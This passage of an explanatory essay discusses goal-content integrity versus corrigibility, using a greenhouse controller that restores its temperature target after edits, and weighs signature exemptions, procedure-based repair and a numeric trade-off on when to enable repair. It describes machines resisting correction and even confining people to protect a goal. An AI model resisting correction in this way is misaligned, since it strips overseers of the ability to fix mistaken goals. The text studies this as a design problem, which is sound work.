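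A machine can resist correction without any repair rule, because protecting a goal from change usually helps to achieve it. Fourie lists this tendency, known as goal-content integrity, among the instrumental goals in the literature. It conflicts with corrigibility, the property of accepting correction, which other researchers work on. Grounding the goal in the needs of others doesn't remove this conflict. A machine whose goal is to keep people alive has a strong reason to stop them from giving it a different goal, even if its current idea of keeping them alive involves confining them.

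A shared language handles this somewhat better, because speakers can persuade one another. A grower who thinks "warm" should refer to the leaves can give reasons. But the machine has to let those reasons change its goal, and bad reasons could then change it too.

One practical answer is that the machine could restore its target after any edit except one that carries the grower's digital signature. This works as long as nobody steals the key and the machine doesn't try to keep the grower from signing. Over a longer period, the label problem affects this exemption instead of the goal, because the machine must still identify who counts as the grower after the business changes hands or the machine's own concepts change.

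Another answer is to let the machine repair a procedure instead of a number. If it restores "use the target that the grower last confirmed", the grower's change from 18 °C to 16 °C no longer counts as damage. But the procedure may be wrong, for example if the grower's children take over and know nothing about tomatoes. The machine will then protect the procedure as firmly as it once protected the temperature.

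How much repair a designer should want depends on whether the goal is more likely to be damaged or to need correction. Suppose the grower's first attempt at a goal has a 20% chance of containing a mistake the grower would notice within a year, and a 5% chance of being damaged in that time. Full repair saves a correct goal from damage in 80% × 5% = 4% of cases, but it blocks a needed correction in 20%. If the two failures are equally bad, the grower should leave repair off in the first year. After ten good winters, including some with blight and some with the lamp, the chance of an undiscovered mistake may have fallen below 1%, and repair becomes the better choice. This estimate holds only for conditions like those ten winters, so a new heater or crop would be a reason to switch repair off again.
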